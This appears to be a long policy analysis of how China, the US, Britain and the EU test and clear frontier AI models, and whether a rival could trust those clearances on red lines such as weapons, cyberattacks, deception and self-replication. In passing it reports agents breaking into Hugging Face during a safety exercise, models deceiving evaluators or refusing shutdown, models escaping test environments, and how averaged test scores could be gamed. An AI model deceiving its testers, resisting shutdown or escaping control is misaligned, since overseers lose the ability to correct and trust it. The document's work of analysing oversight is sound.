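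A service's possible influence on the public therefore triggers both procedures. The Beijing scientists wanted registration to depend on computing power or capability instead. China's registry is large, but a company generally doesn't have to register a model that only its own engineers use, even if it is far more capable than a chatbot with a million users that must be registered.

### What the provider hands over

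Most of what foreigners know about the algorithm filings comes from the instruction manual. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) studied the manual's screenshots and found that providers had to name every training dataset, give its source, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. Providers also had to upload a safety self-assessment as a PDF. The manual did not show what the self-assessment had to contain, and the CAC does not publish the files.

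The public version of a filing was usually a single page with six short answers. The social media company Weibo, for example, said that for its list of popular searches it adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could practically have guessed this. They also found no sign that the CAC received the code or direct access to the algorithms, although some foreign observers had assumed it did.

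Much more is public about the self-assessment for generative AI, because the government has published the standard it rests on. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that writes AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance, drafted it. The standard is formally voluntary, but TC260 wrote it to support filing, registration and testing, so a provider that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release new models.

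The drafters included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the police ministry. Companies normally help write technical standards, and they know the technology best, but this means that the developers helped write the standard used to assess them.

Much of the assessment consists of reading the provider's paperwork. The assessor checks whether the provider has rules for data annotation, keeps records of security audits, and had a different person review each annotator's work. The provider randomly samples each source of training data and may not use a source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. It also maintains a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

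### The tests and their pass marks

The provider then tests the model itself with three banks of questions, all of which it has to update at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content of the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
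| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. The rest concern business misconduct, other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The third question bank prevents companies from passing by making the model refuse all delicate questions. It must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, which the model has to answer.

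These are real tests with numerical thresholds, and a foreign expert can see exactly what they require. But the pass marks are averages over all the risks, so they are a poor safeguard against any single one. Suppose a provider has a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25 but answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5%. Even if all 50 were in the sample, it would score 95% and pass. The refusal test is only slightly stricter. If 20 of its 500 questions are about terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would still pass with a refusal rate of 96%.

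No sensible company would release such a model, and officials would probably notice if one did. Still, an average is a bad way to judge whether a model helps people make weapons, because even one useful answer could be unacceptable. It is a reasonable way to judge a chatbot's politeness, where one bad answer in ten is a nuisance.

The company also writes its own test questions. The drafters suggest that one way to make a model safer is for the company to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. If the company uses the same questions for training and for the final test, a high score may only show that the model has learned those questions.

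### From application to public list

Providers apply through the cyberspace office in their own region, and the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing. The standard is also meant for regulators and outside testing bodies, so officials can run the same tests as providers or put their own questions to the model. They publish neither the questions nor the scores, so foreigners can't tell how much a clearance depends on the regulator's own testing and how much on the company's report.

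GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that by February the authorities in Beijing had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months. Companies in the city had filed 216 large models by then. This guidance would make the refusal rate hard to interpret even if it were known, because an office that coaches weak applicants until they pass will refuse few of them, though their services may be better as a result.

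Providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these are counts of services and applications, so they don't show how many models or companies China has. Filings grew by 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. At that rate, officials can hardly give each service the weeks of expert attention that a search for dangerous abilities may need, although they could reserve that for the strongest models.

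The CAC's notice lists new filings and totals, but not how many applications failed. The regulator's publicised enforcement campaigns give a better idea of what it punishes. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, records that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, finds that local penalties mostly concern unacceptable content and missing filings. In June 2025, for instance, Shanghai officials summoned the makers of a companion app because its virtual characters had produced vulgar material.

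These campaigns show a foreign government that Chinese regulators watch the consumer market closely and can remove products from it, a power that any agreement on red lines would need. However, the campaigns are not evidence that anyone has looked for dangerous abilities.

### Where the tests miss the red lines

The Beijing scientists' five red lines have only loose counterparts in the standard.

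| Red line | Nearest requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | None | Any test of whether the model can copy or improve itself |
| Power seeking | None | Any test of whether the model acquires resources or influence |
| Weapons | Bans on promoting terrorism, endangering national security and harming people's health | A measure of how much the model helps someone who wants to build a weapon |
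| Cyberattacks | Monitoring for attacks on the model | Any test of whether the model can attack other systems |
| Deception | Bans on harmful falsehoods, and checks for hidden backdoors | Any test of whether the model misleads its testers |

Of the agreed red lines, weapons come closest to being covered by China's safety assessments. A provider could include questions about nerve agents in its question bank under terrorism or national security, and careful providers may well do so. But the tests would only show whether the finished model answers them. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens and good refusal training would pass as easily as a model that knows nothing about them. Users of an open-weight model can also train away its refusals, which would expose abilities the tests never measured.

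In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document as the basis for the self-assessments of the time, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from later that year, notes that the document advised providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse in cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It set no concrete tests for any of them. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, left these risks out, and the final version's list of 31 risks also omits them. The filing process therefore contains no binding test for weapons assistance, cyberattack or loss of control.

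The main reason is that the system grew out of information control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and working conditions as secondary concerns. That had not changed much by July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that people close to the regulators still defined safety as security and information control. The leading laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance. If companies run only the tests that regulators require, and those tests cover content, other risks may go untested.

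Sabio advises companies that the filing regime generally doesn't cover systems for their own employees, and usually doesn't cover internal research and development either. Yet several red lines are most likely to be crossed before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were taking part in a safety exercise, not serving customers. If the same thing had happened inside a Chinese laboratory, the filing rules would probably not have required anyone to assess the model beforehand.

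Other rules cover a little more. A CAC regulation of September 2025 requires most network operators to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial authorities within four hours. An escaped model that damaged computers might well trigger this duty, but only after the damage had occurred. TC260 has also published a voluntary emergency guide for generative AI services, which gives serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks as examples of major incidents.

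In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments published draft rules on the ethics review of AI research, the most relevant proposal for unreleased systems. The draft would require a second review by outside experts for certain kinds of development work, including highly autonomous decision systems. An expert panel could notice a dangerous project long before the filing office would. However, the draft listed work by its purpose, so a general-purpose model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking might not be covered.

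### The turn towards frontier risks

China's official guidance is now much broader than its tests. In September 2025 TC260 and the national emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of nearly thirty risks with suggested remedies. The framework warns that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggests keeping sensitive material on them out of training data. Against loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Sheehan and Singer, it is also the first authoritative Chinese document to acknowledge that open-weight models carry risks of their own, though its remedy is little more than stronger assessment of the flaws that such models pass on.

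Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two research bodies, one of which belongs to the CAC, that helped TC260 draft it under the CAC's guidance. This version is voluntary too. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations.

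The new version deals at length with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the framework's advice to personnel management: each agent should have an identity and as few permissions as possible, a human should approve risky operations, and an agent's credentials should be withdrawn when it is taken out of service. The framework also discusses real models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, and it sorts risks into five grades. This brings it close to the Beijing red lines on deception and power seeking. It also treats supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, so the two governments could agree on "safety" and mean rather different things.

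Officials have begun to talk in similar terms. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The CAC has also warned about biological risks this year, but these warnings do not require developers to test anything.

In May the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry went further with a joint policy on agents, which names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by agents. This is more than advice, but it is hard to show that a company has violated a duty to improve. A mandatory national standard for agent safety, which China has begun to draft, would be the decisive change. Brian Tse of Concordia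 AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind.

Some actual testing takes place outside the filing system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has an AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 and has tested 15 open-source coding models. Coding models matter for the red line on cyberattacks because a model has to write working code to break into a computer. These evaluations are voluntary, and the TC260 standard does not require a CAICT result. Because the models are open source, foreigners can check the results themselves.

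Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its voluntary frameworks into standards and regulations much faster than the United States does. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content, where binding rules took effect in September 2025, a year after the first framework. But TC260 had already published practical guidance on labelling in August 2023, so the work took at least two years. Checking whether a video carries a label is also far easier than checking whether a model could help someone make a virus, so a binding test for the latter may take longer.

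### Two Chinese views of the gap

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law is among the main drafters of the TC260 standard and led one of two scholarly drafts of a national AI law. She says oversight of frontier models depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reporting. If she is right, the Chinese government often learns of a model's dangerous ability only because someone in the laboratory decides to report it. A foreign government that relies on the CAC would then be relying indirectly on that person too.

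Ng, who works at Concordia AI, is more hopeful. She argues that the registry and the self-assessments could be used for frontier risks if regulators became worried about those risks. Companies already have to report to the CAC before launching a service. The CAC could tell them to also assess, for example, whether the model helps with biological weapons, without needing a new agency or law.

The two views are compatible, since Zhang describes how oversight works now and Ng describes what the existing tools would allow. Evidence since Ng's 2024 talk is mixed. The final standard omitted the frontier risks, which suggests that regulators were not yet worried enough to use the tools as she described. The frameworks, Wang's warning and the planned agent standard suggest that they are growing more worried.

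Even so, adding a chapter to the self-assessment would be the easy part. Weapons experts would have to write the questions, and testers would need a version of the model without its trained refusals, because those can hide what the model can do. The pass mark could not be an average score. Unless the CAC or somebody independent repeated the tests, the result would also depend on the developer's honesty, which is another form of Zhang's concern. Because the filing comes before a public launch, the tests would still come too late for anything that happens during development.

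A national AI law could close that last gap, and in July 2026 the planning commission called for faster work on one. Both scholarly drafts contained special requirements for systems above a certain size, according to Ng, but both listed exemptions for open-source AI. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, so a broad exemption could free some of the country's strongest systems from those requirements.

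### Who the regulators answer to

The CAC is both a government regulator and part of the Communist Party's system for controlling information. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, also runs the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, a Politburo Standing Committee member and Xi Jinping's chief of staff, ranks above the CAC and has a position on that commission. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly.

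This makes the CAC a formidable supervisor of companies. A developer that defies it has no independent court or friendly legislature to turn to, and the regulator's superiors can settle any dispute directly. The same arrangement leaves the CAC with no independence from the state. If it discovered a dangerous model that the leadership wanted to keep, nobody in this chain of command would have both the authority and the motive to object. The arrangement does help outsiders in one way, because if evidence emerged that the CAC had known of a breach for months, the leadership would find it difficult to claim that it had not known too.

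Chinese AI companies are also becoming less separate from the state. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that both central and local governments want stakes in AI start-ups. Asia Society describes "rapid response groups", set up in 2018 under the Central Military Commission, that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. A modified copy of a filed model could reach the military this way, and the filing would not show it.

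The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes, is a network of existing institutions, not an agency, so it does not test models itself. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and several of them run evaluations. Triolo sees this arrangement as typical of Beijing, which often spreads work on a strategic technology over several overlapping bodies. If an American official asked CnAISDA for a second opinion on a Chinese clearance, it would have to pass the question on to a member.

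The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable of them. It trains large models itself, so its staff understand how such systems work, and its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks. But it competes with some of the companies whose models it might evaluate. Triolo finds little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect the CAC's decisions. China thus has people who could test for several of the red lines and a regulator that could compel companies to submit to the tests, but no procedure for the two to work together.

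### What Washington could infer from a filing number

China's system most clearly fails on coverage, one of the five conditions for a clearance to count as evidence. Suppose 95% of developers that keep to the weapons line would get a filing, along with 90% of those whose models could help with weapons but have learned to refuse. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so an American official who was 80% confident of compliance before seeing the filing would be about 81% confident afterwards. Better testers or a more independent CAC would not change this result if they kept testing for the same things.

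The skill of Chinese evaluators is harder to assess from abroad. One report from the early days of the algorithm registry describes ByteDance employees explaining their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language. That was at least four years ago, and Chinese evaluators have learned a lot since. Several developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, but testing a large agent thoroughly does take a lot of computing power.

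The regulator sees most of what reaches the Chinese public but far less of anything else. The standard calls for a new safety assessment when a provider makes an important update, but the provider does this assessment itself. A filing is therefore better evidence about the model a company launched than about the one it is running a year later.

Chinese authorities publicly punish companies for vulgar chatbots and missing paperwork, but they have no comparable record of announcing that a domestic model could help build a weapon or escape from its test environment. Officials with careers in propaganda would have to approve any such announcement. The silence could mean that there is nothing to report, that nobody has looked, or that findings were reported only to Cai Qi.

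The strongest point of China's system is that its findings reach foreign readers unaltered, because the CAC publishes its notices online instead of passing them through diplomats. But the notices give only a name and a number, so there is little to alter. The public standard is more useful to a foreign analyst than the list of companies that have met it, because it shows what the assessments did not have to cover. The coming agent standard will be informative in the same way. If it includes a test for loss of control with its own pass mark, and developers have to run that test before an agent leaves the laboratory, Chinese clearances will start to provide some evidence about whether red lines are being kept.

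## What American, British and European oversight shows a rival

Chinese officials who wanted to check American developers against the red lines would have no federal list of filings to start from. The US government tests models by agreement with the companies, and its main testing centre stopped publishing results in June 2026. Britain also relies on voluntary access but has more results to show. The European Union and some American states have binding laws, under which companies disclose some information to the public and more to officials.

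### Voluntary tests at CAISI

The testing centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models. NIST announced the agreements with the last three in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to that announcement, CAISI can test models before and after their release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards.

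This lets CAISI's testers see much more of what a model can do than China's filing process requires. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Another arrangement covers part of the red line on weapons. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological proliferation risks in a Top Secret environment. The government and the company also built nuclear safeguards classifiers together and are sharing the method with other developers.

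The weakness of this oversight is that a company can withhold a model from CAISI. If CAISI does find something alarming, the finding has no legal effect, because CAISI can neither license a model nor stop its release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

Washington has other ways to intervene. This year it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a minor part in these decisions. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took it offline, but the result apparently had little influence on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

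Beijing could read these episodes in two ways. They show that the US government will impose heavy costs on a leading American company, which it would have to do to enforce a red line. But the controls on Mythos kept it from foreigners while approved American users could still use it. A government that only wanted to protect its technological lead might have done the same.

CAISI's mission gives China another reason for doubt. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, it also told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and "to ensure US dominance of international AI standards" (Oduro 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). CAISI has also assessed Chinese models. Beijing would be relying on an institution that works for its competitor to certify that competitor's companies, even if CAISI did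 its work honestly.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order on advanced AI gave intelligence officials a leading role in testing. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, he postponed an earlier version in May, hours before the planned announcement, because he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. That draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days and that the signed order allows up to 30.

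The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The benchmark sets the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

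A developer can then voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come before the public one. The order expressly rules out reading these steps as a mandatory licence or clearance.

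An order making review mandatory might not have been lawful. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that a president can create only voluntary review without Congress, because existing national-security laws give no obvious basis for compelling a company to submit a model. Companies may still feel pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those who stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

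The government may now be better able to test models itself. A former federal official told CyberScoop that companies had guided officials closely through earlier evaluations, explaining what they expected a model to do, but that officials now felt ready to run the tests themselves. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell was less confident, telling SecureWorld it was unclear which agency had the staff and expertise to keep up.

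The benchmark covers only one of the five Beijing red lines. It measures how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, so a model that scores poorly could still deceive its testers or help someone design a pathogen.

### Why Washington learns more than Beijing

The NSA's benchmark is classified, so Chinese analysts cannot read its pass marks or see what it leaves out, whereas American analysts can do both with China's public safety standard for generative AI. Even American developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the NSA's criteria, according to Ropes & Gray. If the two countries agreed on a red line for cyberattacks, China could not tell whether the American threshold lay above or below it.

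China can't see the test results either. Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA's test flags 90% of models that cross the cyberattack line and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. A model is then 9.5 times as likely to go unflagged if its developer complies as if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. American officials who were 80% confident of compliance would become about 97% confident after seeing no flag. China sees only that the company has released a model. The release would look much the same whether the NSA found nothing, found a problem and advised the company to add safeguards, or never received the model, so the likelihood ratio for China is close to 1.

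The American government has good reasons for the secrecy. A published threshold would give foreign hackers some idea of which attacks American defenders fear. It could also reveal something about American offensive abilities, since the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending its own. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms control, where information that would reassure a rival also helps the rival do harm. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, but it doesn't require them to publish anything.

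CAISI's reports were the obvious exception to this secrecy until June. That month, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House reply it quoted neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. CAISI continued to test models internally. Officials had also told it to remove its May announcement of the new agreements from the web.

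Later events support the account. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* confirmed that the centre was still not publishing its research, three months after the order's main deadlines. The centre had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

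The Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit organisation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the new framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Beijing is unlikely to get the rules of the test by asking if an American organisation couldn't get them by suing.

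### What Britain publishes, and whose ally it is

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so it relies on developers to let it test models before release. But Levi and colleagues regard its role as more institutionalised than that of its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, with CAISI receiving 10 million dollars a year.

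Developers publish some of the British findings in the documents where they describe their tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that it couldn't publish. A Chinese reader can learn from these documents that a government institute attacked the models and got past some of their defences. But each company decides what to publish and could leave out a finding that embarrassed it.

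UK AISI also publishes its own research and Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Chinese laboratories can use Inspect to test any open-weight model, including American ones. They can't repeat a British test of a private model with its safeguards off, because they don't have access to the model. For the most dangerous systems, they therefore depend on the written report.

How much such a report proves depends on details that a short summary may omit. Suppose testers build a simulated company network and tell a model to take control of it. If the model fails in all of 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the upper limit drops to about 3%. A Chinese analyst who learns only that the model "did not complete the attack" can't tell these results apart. The analyst would also want to know whether anybody was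 defending the network and how much computing time each run had, because a model that fails in an hour may succeed in a day.

Britain is not neutral between the United States and China either. UK AISI has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI on sharing research and model testing. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, and that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. GCHQ and the NSA have cooperated closely since the Second World War. A British clearance of an American model therefore looks to Beijing like evidence from an American ally.

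UK AISI also needs the goodwill of American developers, who could stop giving it early access to their models. If that access revealed that the US government was secretly using a forbidden model, UK AISI would have to accuse Britain's most important ally and risk losing the access. It could still report the violation, but Beijing has little reason to count on that.

British evidence is stronger on breaches by companies. An American model that attacked computers on its own would harm British hospitals and banks, so the British government has its own reasons to look for one. A British report that an American model is dangerous would be more credible than a favourable one, because it would go against the interests of Britain's ally and the model's supplier.

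### Binding law in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of the Western laws. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and cooperate with regulators. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, so on paper the Act is closer to the Beijing red lines than the American order or the Chinese standard is.

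Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Most of what the Commission learns stays confidential. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, which is useful for copyright questions but reveals little about weapons. The technical documentation and incident reports go to officials. A Chinese observer would see a withdrawal from the market but might not learn of a problem that a company fixed quietly.

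The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. The Commission can therefore examine models from both rivals under one set of rules, whereas neither CAISI nor the CAC can examine the other country's private models. The EU also has trade disputes with Washington and no AI company on the scale of the American ones, so Beijing might find the Commission somewhat more credible than London. But the Act exempts systems for military and national security purposes, and it generally does not cover research until a model reaches the market, so a Commission finding would be poor evidence about a secret state programme.

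In the United States, the binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. China's filing rules mostly don't cover such internal models. But the California summaries are confidential, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

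According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. From that date they must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The state is also setting up a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists. They can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they won't see unreleased models, but a foreign government can read the same material and check whether the scientists' conclusions follow from it.

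Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor inside a company can find out whether staff follow the published framework, which nobody can tell from the framework alone. The audits' value to Beijing will depend on how much of them becomes public and on who chooses and pays the auditor.

These state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override it with a single national standard. Congress had not passed one by June. A rival that relied on disclosures in California would therefore depend on a law that the US government wants to replace.

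### The White House accord

Trump responded to the alarming incidents of 2026 with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promise internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also promise to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to accept outside audits and oversight by their boards.

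The accord goes further than the state laws in some respects, because it covers training and addresses models that break into other systems, much like the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It creates no legal duty, though Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies keep their promises. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them.

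The accord mostly shows Beijing what Washington has chosen not to require. If a company stopped its audits next year, the government might not know, and it could impose no penalty even if it found out. At federal level, even incident reporting is still largely up to companies. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has 120 days to report on AI risks. Its charter proposes to examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Triolo pointed out that the incident channel with Beijing depends on such a duty.

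### Do courts, journalists and opponents make the findings credible?

Americans often argue that their oversight deserves more trust than China's because judges, reporters and opposition politicians can expose a government that lies. CAISI's history in 2026 is a fair test of that argument, with mixed results.

American press coverage helps a Chinese analyst judge how far to trust an American regulator. The public knows that the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after only four days, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. It also knows about the pause in publication and, from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press, about a recent request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office. Nobody outside China has comparable information about disputes inside the CAC.

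But these reports concerned personnel and procedure, and none revealed a test result that the government had suppressed. That may be because the government suppressed none, or because officials who will talk about office politics won't risk prosecution by disclosing a classified evaluation. The second explanation matters more now that testing is moving towards the NSA than it did when a civilian office did most of it.

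The courts and Congress have achieved less. The lawsuit over the testing framework produced an agreement but not the key documents, and members of Congress asked questions but didn't get the reports restored. State governments may be more useful. New York's governor belongs to the opposition party and doesn't answer to the president, so she can contradict a federal clearance without losing her job. However, the state's scientists have no right to enter a federal laboratory.

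The removals, however, give Beijing reason to doubt American oversight. Transformer attributes the removal of Burns partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If officials can lose their posts over a former employer, Beijing may reasonably ask what would happen to one who reported that the Pentagon was using a forbidden model. The Associated Press quotes critics who fear that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true. A better-funded centre under tighter political control would give Washington better evidence, but Beijing would find that evidence harder to believe.

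The US government also uses the models it is supposed to judge. The June order directs officials to make covered frontier models available to federal agencies for cyber defence, and the NSA is interested in cyber attack as well. Asia Society notes that close cooperation between Washington and the leading laboratories can strengthen Beijing's impression that they are becoming part of the national-security state.

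Suppose American openness gives a state-backed breach a one in five chance of becoming public before a clearance is issued. In the earlier worked example, this would raise belief in compliance after a clearance only slightly, from about 86% to about 88%.

### Four regimes and five conditions

| Condition | China | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the red line | Mostly content; a standard for agents is in preparation | Cyber abilities and some weapons risks; thresholds classified | Tests cover security and safety risks, but no binding rules | Closest match in law |
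| The regulator can test for it | Capable laboratories, outside the filing process | Strong specialists, small civilian budget | Best-funded civilian testers | Broad legal powers, still new |
| It sees the models that matter | Services for the public | What companies volunteer, including unreleased models | What companies volunteer, including unreleased models | Models on the European market; no military systems |
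| It would report a breach | No known case of reporting a dangerous ability | No duty to publish; political pressure on CAISI | Reports flaws in American models, but is an ally | Can act against companies from either rival |
| The finding reaches the rival unaltered | Yes, but only as a name and number | No model assessments since June 2026 | In part, often through the developer's own documents | Mostly confidential |

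American testers look for more of the dangers that matter than Chinese testers do, but they show a foreign government almost nothing. China publishes its standard and its list of cleared services, but it tests mainly for other things. Neither country's regime gives the other good reason to be more confident that its rival is keeping to the red lines. The British and European regimes are better in several rows, but neither could provide evidence of what the US or Chinese government does in secret.

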